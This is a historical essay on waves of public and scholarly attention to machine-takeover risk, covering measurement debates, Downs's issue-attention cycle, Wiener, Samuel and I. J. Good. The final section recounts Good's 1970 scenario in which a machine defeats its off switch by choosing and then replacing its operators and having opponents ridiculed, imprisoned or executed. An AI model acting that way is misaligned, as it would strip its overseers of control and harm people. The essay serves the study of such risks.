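# Waves of attention to machine takeover risk, from the 1950s to 2026

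## What counts as a wave and how attention is measured

Machine takeover is an outcome in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems, rather than people, hold decisive power over what happens. Scientists have worried about it in print since about 1950, and attention to it has come in waves. In each wave, newspapers, researchers or politicians pay markedly more attention to the danger, and then most of them turn to something else. Some waves left institutes, funding and a vocabulary that people still use, while others left little beyond a few essays.

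A takeover could happen suddenly, or gradually, as people hand over decisions until they can't take them back. The sudden version dominates the scholarly literature. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026), a critical review of that literature, describes its central idea as power-seeking intelligences seizing control of critical infrastructure or of humanity as a whole.

Job loss, bias and misuse are separate subjects from machine takeover because they leave people in charge, although journalists and campaigners often group them together. A company that replaces its clerks with software still makes the decisions. People are also still giving the orders when a hiring program marks down women or a criminal uses a chatbot to write a virus, even if the harm is serious. *Artificial intelligence and existential risk* (Nerlich, 2023) reproduces a BBC summary of the dangers that the Center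 for AI Safety, an American non-profit, was warning about in May 2023: chemical weapons, misinformation, the concentration of power in few hands, and "enfeeblement", meaning that humans come to depend on machines. The first three are things that people do with AI. Only enfeeblement leads naturally to a takeover, and it does so without any machine attacking anyone.

Superintelligence here means a machine intellect far better than the best humans in practically every field. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Existential risk overlaps with takeover risk but also includes other dangers, such as an engineered plague that ends humanity while people still control every computer. AI safety is research and policy work meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, including loss of control. Alignment is the part of AI safety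 concerned with making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. An AI winter is a period when funding for AI research and confidence in it fall sharply, as they did from 1987.

### The surges in outline

- 1950 to 1964: the mathematicians Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener warn that machines could slip out of human control, while most of the public argument about machines concerns automation and jobs.
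- 1959 to 1992: the statistician I. J. Good describes an "ultraintelligent machine" that could design still better machines. Few people take this up, and the period is mostly one long lull.
- 1993 to 2013: the science-fiction writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge and the computer scientist Bill Joy revive the subject, and the first institutes devoted to it appear.
- 2014 to 2015: the physicist Stephen Hawking, the entrepreneur Elon Musk and the philosopher Nick Bostrom carry it into the mainstream press. A quieter stretch follows, from 2016 to 2022.
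- 2023: after the company OpenAI releases its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, researchers and company heads sign public warnings. Governments respond, and then political interest recedes in 2024 and 2025.
- September 2026: the most recent surge, and too recent for anyone to know what it will leave behind.

No single data series covers all the waves, so there is no fixed threshold that a rise in attention must cross to count as one. The evidence for the 1950s and 1960s consists of lectures, books and newspaper articles. Proper counts begin in the 1980s, and they often conflict.

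### What researchers can count

News articles are the obvious place to start because their archives go back furthest. But large-scale work on how people talk about AI "remains relatively small", according to Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, partly because AI only recently drew wide public attention. Much of that work relies on the New York Times, which Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, found was the dominant source in six of the most comprehensive earlier studies. They instead gathered articles from 18 of the world's most visited free English-language news sites, for the six months on either side of ChatGPT's release, and found that coverage of AI rose tenfold. They collected the articles through Google Search, which may favour recent pages, and could not tell whether this had inflated the rise.

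A tenfold rise in articles about AI also doesn't necessarily mean a tenfold rise in articles about takeover. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) sorted Swedish press articles by the kind of risk they discussed. From January 2023, the number of articles on short-term risks jumped, while the number on long-term risks, which included existential risks, increased more modestly. Most articles made no core argument about risk.

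The choice of search words also affects the results. Nerlich searched a news database for "existential risk" together with AI and found over 2,000 English-language articles since 2005, with a clear upturn only from around 2017, two years after Hawking and Musk had made their best-known warnings. But Musk had called AI our "biggest existential threat", and Hawking had spoken of "the end of the human race". Nerlich's search would find an article quoting either of them only if it also contained the exact words "existential risk". Some of the upturn after 2017 may therefore reflect wider use of that phrase.

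Polls ask people directly instead of relying on news coverage, but they are no help with the early waves, because as of 2017 the available polls on AI were recent and nobody had repeated them over time. Results also depend on the form of the question. Many people will say they are worried when asked whether AI could threaten humanity, even if they rarely think about it. Hardly any of them may mention AI when asked to name the most important problem facing the country. A lull can therefore show up in how much people think about AI without showing up in how many say it worries them, or the reverse.

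Counts of academic papers depend heavily on how the subject is defined. In September 2024, Bareis and colleagues searched two large databases of peer-reviewed work for papers on AI and existential risk. They found 233 results and kept 81 after removing duplicates and screening first the abstracts, then the full texts. *Still a drop in the bucket*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), counted about 45,000 "AI safety-related" articles for 2018 to 2023, more than 500 times as many. The different dates explain little of this gap. ETO used a machine-learning model to apply a loose definition, and warns that it produces false positives, whereas Bareis and colleagues excluded papers that mentioned existential risk only in passing. They also note that much of the debate takes place in blogs, books and commentaries, which neither count would include. Language also affects the totals. ETO's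 *AI safety* reports that Chinese organisations contributed to 12% of safety papers from 2019 to 2024, but it counts only papers in English.

Growth in AI safety research is also a loose measure of rising concern about takeover. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* tracked three big machine-learning conferences and found that the share of safety papers rose more than 25-fold between 2019 and 2026. The largest category was interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, which many people pursue out of scientific curiosity or to fix bugs.

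Funding and staff numbers are probably the best measure of a wave's lasting effects, but the worst for dating its peak. A grant may arrive years after the newspaper article that prompted it, and one rich donor can double a small field's budget in a year without press coverage. Companies seldom publish what they spend on safety. Headcounts depend on who is counting. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) puts the field at about 1,100 full-time workers in 2025, up from 400 in 2022, but both figures are one observer's estimates.

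### Thirty years of the New York Times

*Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), by Ethan Fast of Stanford and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, provides the most detailed long-run count of fears about losing control of AI. Horvitz had co-chaired a panel on the long-term future of AI for the field's main American scientific society in 2008–2009, and he and Fast drew on its work when they chose which hopes and fears to count.

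Fast and Horvitz searched every article that the New York Times published between January 1986 and May 2016, more than 3 million, and extracted the little over 8,000 paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, separately rated each paragraph on five-point scales for how relevant it was to AI and how optimistic or pessimistic it sounded. They also marked yes or no for each item on a list of hopes and concerns. One of the concerns was "loss of control", which Fast and Horvitz explained as humans losing control of powerful AI systems, as in scenarios like Skynet (the rogue military network in the *Terminator* films) or the film *Ex Machina*.

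Since three readers will often disagree, the pair needed a rule for when a label should stand. They tried out the options on a different concern, military applications of AI, by rereading every paragraph that at least one worker had ticked for it and judging for themselves whether the tick was right:

| Ticks required | Precision (labelled paragraphs that deserve the label) | Recall (deserving paragraphs that get the label) |
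|---|---|---|
| One | 81% | 100% |
| Two | 100% | 59% |
| Three | 100% | 18% |

Fast and Horvitz required only one tick to apply a label, although this meant about one label in five would be wrong. Stricter rules would have discarded too much of their limited data, because they found only 231 mentions of loss of control across the thirty years.

The 100% in the top row is higher than true recall, as Fast and Horvitz acknowledge in a footnote. They reread only paragraphs with at least one tick, so a paragraph that all three workers had overlooked could never count as a miss, and the one-tick rule was bound to score perfectly. A bigger gap is that they measured no error rate for loss of control itself. Loss of control is vaguer than killer drones, which are fairly easy to recognise in a newspaper paragraph, so I would be surprised if workers labelled it more accurately.

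 If the military error rate did carry over, roughly 44 of the 231 mentions would be false.

The count for loss of control probably also leaves out some paragraphs about takeover, because the list had a separate entry for a harmful "singularity", in which machines replace or kill humans.

Subject to those reservations, the share of AI articles that mention loss of control more than tripled between the 1980s and the mid-2010s. Coverage of AI as a whole fell with the AI winter of 1987, reached its lowest point in 1995 and climbed steeply from late 2009. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one throughout, even as fear of losing control grew. The 231 mentions over thirty years average fewer than eight a year, which is too few to support claims about any particular year in the 1980s or 1990s. Fast and Horvitz also trained a classifier on their labels and ran it on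 Reddit posts from 2010 to 2015. It showed a similar rise, which is some evidence that the trend did not just reflect the choices of one newspaper's editors.

For the years before 1986, only abstracts, short descriptions of each article, were available. Between 1956 and 1986, 40 abstracts mention AI, the first in 1977, and 247 mention robots. The robots of the 1950s are mostly guided missiles, and those of the 1960s and 1970s are mostly spacecraft. Worry about jobs appears in the early 1980s, along with the first report of a robot killing a factory worker. The abstracts are weak evidence that nobody was discussing takeover, because a search for "AI" and "robot" could easily miss an article about Wiener, who wrote about automation and cybernetics, his name for the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

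### Why two counts disagree about 2014 and 2015

For a 2024 article in The Conversation, Erik Bleich and Christopher Star of Middlebury College collected every piece containing "apocalypse" or "apocalyptic" in the New York Times, the Wall Street Journal and the Washington Post from 1980 to 2023. They removed articles centred on religion and entertainment, which left 9,380 that mentioned nuclear war, disease, climate change or AI. Nuclear war was mentioned most until the end of the Cold War. Climate change and disease overtook it in the 1990s, climate change was mentioned most in the 2000s and 2010s, and Covid-19 then caused a spike in mentions of disease. AI was "practically absent" through 2015 but passed nuclear war for the first time in 2023.

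For 2014 and 2015, Fast and Horvitz found that fear of losing control of AI was several times its earlier level, while Bleich and Star found almost nothing. Both can be right because they measured different things. Fast and Horvitz measured the fraction of AI articles that raised this fear, while Bleich and Star compared AI with three much larger subjects and counted it only where a journalist used one particular word. Bleich and Star's entertainment filter may also have contributed to the difference, since much writing about rogue machines starts from a film. Hawking and three colleagues, for example, tied their May 2014 warning to the Hollywood film *Transcendence*.

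The arithmetic behind the disagreement is simple:

takeover's share of all news = AI's share of all news × takeover's share of AI news

Suppose an invented newspaper prints 100,000 articles a year.

| | Early year | Middle year | Late year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles about AI | 200 (0.2%) | 500 (0.5%) | 5,000 (5%) |
| Of these, articles that mention takeover | 6 (3%) | 45 (9%) | 200 (4%) |
| Takeover's share of all news | 0.006% | 0.045% | 0.2% |

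Between the early and the middle year, takeover triples as a share of AI news, which is the kind of change that Fast and Horvitz reported. Yet the newspaper publishes less than one article a week on the subject, and if one in five of those articles used the word "apocalypse", a search for that word would find nine articles that year. Between the middle and the late year, takeover falls from 9% to 4% of AI news, although the number of takeover articles more than quadruples. Someone looking only at the share would report a lull. Any statement that attention rose or fell therefore has to state its denominator.

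### Downs's issue-attention cycle

The best-known account of why attention rises and falls has nothing to do with machines. The economist Anthony Downs was writing about American concern for the environment when he set out, in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), what he called the issue-attention cycle. It has five stages:

1. Before the public notices, a bad situation exists and some experts or interest groups are already alarmed.
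2. Some dramatic event brings sudden alarm, together with great confidence that society can fix the problem quickly.
3. People gradually realise what a solution would cost, and that part of the problem comes from arrangements that benefit millions of them.
4. Interest declines. Some people lose heart, some push the subject out of their minds, others get bored, and by then another issue is usually entering its own second stage.
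5. The problem enters a long twilight of lesser attention with occasional revivals.

Downs argued that a problem in the fifth stage, having been through the cycle once, almost always gets more attention and effort than one in the first stage, which the public has yet to discover. During the peak, he wrote, governments and others may create new institutions, programmes and policies, and these "almost always persist" after the public has moved on. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which the American government set up early in its War on Poverty and which still existed when poverty had faded as a public issue.

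Takeover risk doesn't fit all of Downs's cycle. Downs thought that conditions were usually worse before the public noticed a problem than afterwards, whereas the danger from AI, if it is real, presumably grows as the machines improve. He also said that problems that go through the cycle share three features: only a minority suffers from them, they arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and they are not, or are no longer, exciting in themselves. The point about benefits applies well to AI, since many people profit from it or enjoy using it, but the point about suffering does not, because nobody has yet lived through a takeover. The point about excitement may not apply either. Downs thought interest in urban problems dropped when riots were no longer on television, but AI may keep producing new events, in which case boredom would take longer to set in than he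 expected.

He offered no data for his claim about institutions. Peters and Hogwood (1985) tested it in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* by coding 2,071 changes to the organisation of the American federal government between 1933 and 1982 according to whether each one created, abolished or replaced a body. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. In five areas they singled out, including defence, welfare and transport, activity was on average 66% higher after the peak than before it. Their figures for housing, which peaked in the 1940s, show no such rise, with 16 changes in the 1930s and an average of about 16 a decade after the peak.

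Peters and Hogwood give Downs only partial support on whether individual organisations survive. New organisations did not typically continue unchanged. More often the government replaced them with successors that addressed similar problems or served similar people. Whether Downs was right then depends on whether an organisation that has been merged, renamed or given a new task counts as a survivor, and the same question arises for institutes that work on AI. Peters and Hogwood also noticed that Downs never made clear whether governments act before or after the public grasps the cost. The order matters a great deal, because an agency that already has staff and a budget when enthusiasm fades is much harder to remove than a proposal. Neither Downs nor Peters and Hogwood offer much evidence about small charities that depend on one donor's grants and, unlike federal agencies, have no laws behind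 them.

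## Turing, Wiener and the automation debate, 1950-1964

Novelists and playwrights imagined machines taking over long before any scientist argued that they might. In *Darwin among the Machines* (1863), the English writer Samuel Butler wrote that people were creating their own successors, and that "war to the death should be instantly proclaimed against them". The robots in Karel Čapek's Czech play *R.U.R.* (1921) kill every human but one. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, an online timeline of early ideas about the danger, also includes Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands* (1947), in which the disaster comes from obedience rather than revolt. Williamson's machines, under orders to serve people and guard them from harm, interfere in every part of human life and lobotomise anyone who resists.

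### Turing on the radio

In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for the Manchester BBC radio programme The '51 Society, Turing (1951) disputed the common view that nobody can make a machine to think for them. He argued that once machine thinking had started, it "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. Turing concluded that people should expect them to take control at some stage.

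Later writers disagree about whether Turing was serious. Oxford University Press' *Alan Turing and evil Artificial Intelligence* argues that he was being ironic, mocking the prophets of doom as much as the utopians. Turing cited *Erewhon*, Butler's satirical novel of 1872. He also called the prospect of machines superseding people "remote" and remarked that pigs or rats threaten us with a similar humiliation.

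That last quotation is weaker evidence than it looks, because it leaves out what came next. *Mocking AI Panic* (2015), which also argues that modern pundits exaggerate, quotes Turing as calling the prospect "remote" but "not astronomically remote", and adding that if it came at all it would almost certainly come within the next millennium. This timeframe suggests he took the prospect more seriously than the comparison with pigs implies. *AI Risk & Opportunity* takes the talk at face value, as an early argument that machines could take control soon after they learned to think. Turing did joke, but he also gave reasons, and his point that machines never die is no weaker for appearing in a funny talk. He probably believed that takeover was possible but a long way off, and enjoyed alarming his listeners. He died in 1954 without having campaigned about it.

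### Wiener's argument

Wiener did campaign. He had done military research during the war. In a 1956 autobiography, quoted in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2017), he described deciding to move from the greatest secrecy to the greatest publicity about the possibilities and dangers of the new machines.

At first, Wiener talked mostly about work. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, his 1950 book for general readers, he expected an "abrupt and final cessation" of demand for purely repetitive factory labour. In a press report reproduced on the website Afflictor, he said the robot factory would take 10 or 20 years to become established, or less if there was a war with Russia.

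Wiener was also already worried about controlling machines. According to Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist*, the New York Times asked him in 1949 for an essay on the coming machine age, turned down two drafts and never printed it. In the second draft, he retold old fables about wishes that go wrong and warned that machines "will do what we ask them to do", which may differ from what we ought to ask.

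Wiener developed this argument more fully a decade later in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), adapted from a lecture he gave in Chicago in December 1959 to a committee of the American Association for the Advancement of Science. He began, much as Turing had, with a popular saying, in this case that nothing can come out of a machine that has not been put into it. People inferred from this that a machine must always remain subject to its makers. Wiener thought both the saying and the inference were wrong.

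Wiener's first reason was speed. He granted that people may eventually be able to understand any machine, but that understanding is no use if it comes after the machine has finished. He compared the operator of a fast machine to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because he cannot sense his body's position. An operator may likewise have an off switch but not know when to use it until it is too late.

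The second was learning. A simple game-playing program gives fixed weights to factors such as the number of pieces and their mobility, and picks the move with the highest score. A learning program also stops from time to time, calculates which weights would have best fitted the wins in its recorded games, and plays on with those. Wiener reported that machines of this kind at IBM could clearly outplay their programmer at checkers (draughts) after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. Since the programmer had not chosen the final weights, he could not say in advance what the machine would do. But Wiener noted that the checkers machines were clumsy in the endgame and the chess machines played like fair amateurs, and he expected the human brain to stay ahead at some level for a long time.

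Wiener also worried that people might give a machine the wrong purpose. He thought generals would probably one day use learning machines to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Humanity would not survive enough nuclear wars for a machine to learn from them, so it would have to learn from war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points in a way that destroyed the country. He told the story of the monkey's paw, a talisman that grants wishes. A man wishes for £200, and an official arrives to say that his son has died in the factory machinery and that the company is sending £200 in consolation. Wiener concluded that when a machine acts too fast to interrupt, people need to be sure beforehand that they have given it the purpose they "really desire" and not just a "colorful imitation" of it.

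Wiener's argument depends on the combination of a badly chosen purpose, speed and learning. A badly chosen purpose does limited harm in a slow machine that someone is watching, and speed alone is what people buy machines for. Learning matters because it prevents the designer from checking everything beforehand. Some of Wiener's examples illustrate this better than others. In one, a bottle factory programmed for maximum output bankrupts its owner, who learns too late that he should have stopped production six months earlier. But six months was enough time for the owner to notice the problem by checking the warehouse. The war machine is a much better example, since the war might be over before anyone understood the machine's plan.

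Wiener also made a more speculative argument by analogy with slavery. We want a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, he wrote, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He supposed that clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their duller Roman masters, and concluded that the rule of the machine that Butler foresaw comes nearer as machines improve. This is the paper's most explicit argument about takeover and its least well supported. Greek philosophers had wishes of their own before they were enslaved, but the checkers program had none, and Wiener did not explain how a machine would acquire them.

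Wiener offers very little remedy. He closes the paper by asking scientists to use their full imagination to examine where their new powers may lead. In a passage from his 1964 book *God & Golem, Inc.* that The Marginalian (2019) reprints, he predicts an ever more demanding struggle against the limits of our intelligence, not a comfortable hammock and "robot slaves".

### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had programmed the checkers machine, disagreed with almost everything Wiener had concluded from it. He replied in *Science* in September 1960. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic," he wrote, in a passage quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that a machine has no will and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, it puts out only what has been put in. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions"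 derived from them by the programmer's rules. Samuel argued that anyone who thinks otherwise must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion too.

Much of this objection misses Wiener's point. The genies in his fables are dangerous because they take orders literally, and the bottle factory can ruin its owner without a will of its own, by producing exactly what he asked for. The phrase about subsidiary intentions is even a partial concession to Wiener, because someone who orders maximum output has in effect also ordered whatever steps lead to it, including some he would have forbidden if he had thought of them.

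Samuel's reply is stronger against the argument from slavery, which only works if machines have wishes that conflict with ours. He also had an answer on learning, which Burck (1964) reported in *Will the computer outwit man?*, a long article for Fortune. Samuel thought the program beat him through perfect memory, accuracy and speed, doing in a few seconds a detailed but unimaginative analysis that would take a person years. This explanation makes the machine less mysterious but no easier to supervise. Wiener's first point still stands if a machine can act in seconds on a decision that would take a person years to check.

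Wiener and Samuel's remaining disagreement was over a question of fact, whether human understanding would keep up with the machines. Samuel expected programs that rewrite their own rules, and programs that give one machine instructions for designing a more powerful one. He was not alarmed, because he thought no machine could do any of this until somebody had shown it how, so people's control would grow along with their understanding. Later developments have been closer to what Wiener expected. *Conjoined Twins*, a historical column in the computing magazine Communications of the ACM, describes today's AI as consisting almost entirely of neural networks that train themselves on large sets of data. Such a system can learn a task without anyone first working out how to do it.

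Samuel allowed one exception, an artificial brain that acted independently of people. He thought this about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. Burck supported him by estimating that the parts would cost more than $1 quintillion, even at 5 cents a brain cell and 1 cent a connection. Burck miscalculated, because the 10 billion cells he gives, with an average of 100 connections each, would cost about $10.5 billion at those prices, roughly a hundred-millionth of his estimate.

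Newspapers covered both men, and Samuel's view made the more reassuring headline. Freethink reproduces a 1960 page on which IBM's experts deny that electronic brains threaten to take over man's world. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, told an audience of social scientists that AI was "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, recalled that Wiener had been relaxed about computers in 1952 and had later developed an "almost paranoid obsession" with automation. But Wiener's unpublished 1949 essay was already gloomy, so his views changed less than Samuel thought. In the 1952 paper that Samuel praised for its good sense, Wiener had said that the danger lay in "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings", and he was still saying something close to this in 1960.

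### Giant brains and lost jobs

The press was frightening readers about thinking machines before Wiener published his first book on the subject. In October 1946, newspapers around the world reported a speech about an "electronic brain" by Viscount Mountbatten, a British admiral. According to Oxford University Press, papers warned in the following years that "the controlled monster" might become "the monster in control" and reduce people to "degenerate serfs". One paper found an early computer nearly as frightening as the atom bomb.

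The first popular book on computers was Edmund Berkeley's *Giant Brains, or Machines That Think* (1949). Berkeley, who had worked in insurance, predicted that the machines would soon match the human brain and eventually surpass it. But his standard for thinking was low. *Conjoined Twins* explains that he counted anything that handled information, moved it from one part to another and had flexible control over the order of its operations. By that standard, readers could build a thinking machine at home from some relays, two light bulbs and a pair of paper-tape readers. Such a simple machine was unlikely to cause much fear, and Berkeley's description of ordinary computers as thinking brains did not catch on.

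In 1964, Burck described three fears about computers. The one that worried "the columnists and commentators" was unemployment. The second was that computers would become so clever that most people would be left in a humiliatingly inferior position. The third was that people would leave important decisions to computers because the answers looked so neat.

This third fear, of gradual takeover, had serious defenders. David L. Johnson, of the University of Washington, and the psychologist Arthur L. Kobler had just warned in *Science* that computers encourage people to escape responsibility, and that military systems might react too fast for the officers nominally in charge. Burck thought they had a point, but that competition would protect business, since a company that handed its judgment to a machine would lose out to smarter rivals. That follows only if human judgment is better. If the machine's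 decisions make more money, competition pushes companies to hand over their judgment. A writer named Cade argued in 1966, in a passage that *AI Risk & Opportunity* quotes, that nations would have to surrender control to "mechanical ministers" or be dominated by nations that already had.

Most of the argument, though, was about jobs. The Wilson Quarterly's *Automation Anxiety* describes automation as a hot topic at the time for the media, social scientists and policymakers. Garvey (2018), in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, describes a selective two-volume bibliography in which the US Department of Labor listed over 800 publications from 1956 to 1963, about a hundred a year, on the implications of automation and other new technology. The list doesn't show what share of all writing about computers concerned jobs, because a labour department would naturally collect work related to labour.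 But nobody seems to have compiled even a short list of publications about machines taking control.

The American Interest's *Lessons from the First Automation Crisis* (2020) reports that the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, campaigned for a 30-hour week at 40 hours' pay. Walter Reuther, who led the car workers, doubted that Americans would use the leisure well. He bargained instead for a guaranteed annual wage, so that employers would gain less from replacing people with machines. In the economic debate, "expansionists" blamed unemployment on weak demand, which would mean ordinary economic policy could cure it, while "structuralists" blamed automation itself. Reuther started between the two camps and moved towards the structuralists as factory jobs kept disappearing. He called for federal job training and aid to distressed communities.

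In 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum about "cybernation", then a term for automation by computer. *To get the whole world out of bed*, an article in the conservative journal Modern Age, described the memorandum as mainly an analysis of automation and unemployment. It reported that the memorandum had 34 signers, including the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal, and that over 500 newspapers and magazines had discussed it within a year. Later in 1964 Johnson set up the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress.

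Many people thought the memorandum's alarm was overdone. Burck called the committee "offbeat". A reviewer in The New York Review of Books cited a Labor Department study of 36 large industries with almost half of all civilian jobs. Sixteen were unlikely to adopt computers in the next ten years, and six would use them only in their offices. Of the fourteen that might let computers control production, eight were already heavily mechanised, which left only six where the change could be much of a shock. In a letter to the same journal, the sociologist Daniel Bell accused Donald Michael, who had written about cybernation, of an "apocalyptic vision". Bell was talking about the economy, and the worst outcome considered in this debate was mass unemployment.

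### What people told an interviewer

Most of this evidence comes from professional writers. Early polling is rare, but Robert S. Lee did survey the public, although he asked about computers in general. *Social Correlates of Public Attitudes Toward New Communication Technologies* (Reese, Shoemaker and Danielson, 1987) dates his survey to 1963 and reports that the public saw the computer as an awesome but useful machine. Lee published his academic account in 1970, but he had already written about the computer's public image in the trade magazine Datamation in December 1966. The contents page of that issue, *The social implications of information processing*, describes a study based on 3,000 personal interviews that found unease over the computer's "purported ability to think".

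Lee distinguished two ways of seeing the computer, as a beneficial tool and as an "awesome thinking machine". The second had little to do with wages. People were bothered by the idea of a machine that thinks, which is closer to Burck's second fear, of humiliation, than to his first. This still falls short of a fear of takeover, since a person can feel belittled by a machine without expecting to take orders from it. A single survey can't show whether the feeling was growing, but it does suggest that people were thinking about more than the columnists' subject, and that a campaigner like Wiener had some public feeling to work with.

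### What remained by 1970

Garvey finds that fears of cybernation were fading by the late 1960s, as it became clear that AI's pioneers could not keep their promises. That fits the timing of the first AI winter but is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because most of the fear had been about automation in factories and offices, which didn't require machines that could think. Unemployment had also fallen by then, as the expansionists had predicted it would once demand recovered.

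The commission delivered its report in 1966. AI research had even stronger institutional support. *Conjoined Twins* recounts that the field's leaders had permanent laboratories at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Stanford and a strong base at what became Carnegie Mellon University. Takeover risk, by contrast, seems to have had no organisation, budget or journal. The best evidence is that in 1970 I. J. Good, the statistician who had written about an intelligence explosion, was still proposing that "an association for considering it should be started".

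Wiener's sentence about purpose lasted, although publishing it in *Science* didn't fund anyone to work on the idea. Decades later, someone posted extracts from the 1960 paper on Less Wrong, an internet forum where people discuss AI risk, under the title *Norbert Wiener's Paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*. The poster was struck by how strongly the extracts overlapped with the forum's own arguments.

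Worry about work got a commission, while worry about control did not. Lee's interviews suggest that people were uneasy about control too, so a likelier reason is that unemployment was already happening. The unemployed had unions that could bargain and strike on their behalf, and a government department already counted them. Nobody had yet lost control of a machine in a way that a statistician could record. Wiener had seen early on that the unions might be allies, but they disappointed him. In a passage reprinted in Radical Notes' *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, he complained that union officials knew all about shop stewardship and wage disputes but were unprepared for the larger questions. The officials' focus was reasonable enough, since their members paid them to argue about wages.

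It also mattered that the two camps asked for different things. Those worried about jobs wanted measures that a president or a car company could carry out, such as a study of retraining or a contract for a guaranteed wage. Wiener asked for honesty, intelligence and imagination, which no official could budget for. He didn't propose a research programme on how to specify a machine's purpose, or a rule about which decisions machines shouldn't make, although such a rule would have followed easily from his example of the war machine. Any official who took an interest would have found that the best-known expert on learning machines, who had built the one in question, said there was no danger.

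However, the difference in what each side won is easy to exaggerate. Downs expected such institutions to last, but the commission was a temporary body whose work ended when it finished its report.

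## Good's ultraintelligent machine and the long lull, 1959-1992

I. J. Good was thinking about machines that design other machines while Wiener was worrying about machines that learn. Good had worked with Turing at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime code-breaking centre. According to the IEEE Computer Society's *Irving John (Jack) Good*, he spent a few weeks in 1958–59 as a consultant to IBM, where one of his jobs was to evaluate the Perceptron, an early neural network. Neural networks learn by adjusting the strength of connections between simple units loosely modelled on nerve cells. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, the documentary-maker James Barrat quotes Good as recalling that neural networks seemed to him as likely as programming to lead to an intelligent machine. Samuel, by contrast, thought that somebody would always have to show a machine how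 to do its work.

In a 1959 report on perceptrons, Good argued that once people had built a good enough machine, for perhaps $100 million, they could have it design a better one. An "explosion" would follow, and people would hand all the problems of science and technology to the machines. In a passage that *AI Risk & Opportunity* quotes, he wrote that this might lead to utopia or to "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled the situation. He thought the important thing was "to give them the aim of serving human beings". Wiener made much the same point about purpose in Chicago that December.

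In 1962 Good described how people might build the first such machine. A baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, but only about a million of those years were in human form. Good inferred that the hard part was to build something with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's intelligence would then cost many times more than the lizard, and a little extra money would buy "the baby Newton". People could educate this machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good guessed that this would happen in 1978 and cost about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. His inference about the lizard is shaky, because what took evolution longest may not take engineers longest.

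### The argument of 1965

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the argument the form that people still quote. It runs as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
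4. There would then be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The third step is fairly sound. If people managed to design the first ultraintelligent machine, a machine far better than people at design should be able to improve on it. The fourth step also requires that the improvements not shrink too quickly. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale of design ability, and each new generation adds half as many points as the one before, first 50, then 25, then 12.5. The machines keep getting better forever but never reach 200. If each generation is instead 10% better than the last, the score passes 200 after eight generations and keeps climbing. Good wrote that the explosion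 would "unquestionably" happen, but his definition doesn't establish which pattern the machines would follow.

Good did answer one objection, from the computer pioneer B. V. Bowden, who had said there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man because it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomic, but thought one costing twice as much could probably be ultraintelligent. His reply works only if extra spending increases intelligence at roughly that rate.

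Good's condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to control it is strange, because a machine that gives honest instructions is already doing what people want, and one that isn't docile could give false ones. The condition makes more sense as a plan for later machines, with the first one advising people on how to control its successors. That plan depends on making the first machine docile, and Good's condition doesn't explain how to do that.

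Barrat points out that writers who quote this passage usually drop the condition. The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke left it out when he repeated the line about the last invention in *The Mind of the Machine* (Playboy, 1968). Good sometimes dropped it too. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge, who revived the argument in the 1990s, quotes another sentence from Good's paper. That sentence forecasts an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century and calls it the last invention that man need make, without the condition.

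In the paper, Good also urged building the machine soon. It opens, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Barrat thinks Good had in mind the nuclear arms race and other looming problems, and that he had already seen computers help save a country at Bletchley. Much of the paper is a theory of how the brain works, because Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry". A reader in 1965 could easily have missed the paper's warning.

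### The off switch and the association

By 1970 Good was paying more attention to control. One obvious safeguard was to cut the machine's power. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes a 1951 warning in which Turing mentioned this safeguard but thought that people would feel greatly humbled even if it worked. Good doubted that it would work. He thought the machine could recommend its own operators, suggest paying them well, and choose older men who weren't worried about losing their jobs. It could then replace them with robots. It could also have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and, if necessary, later imprisoned or executed.

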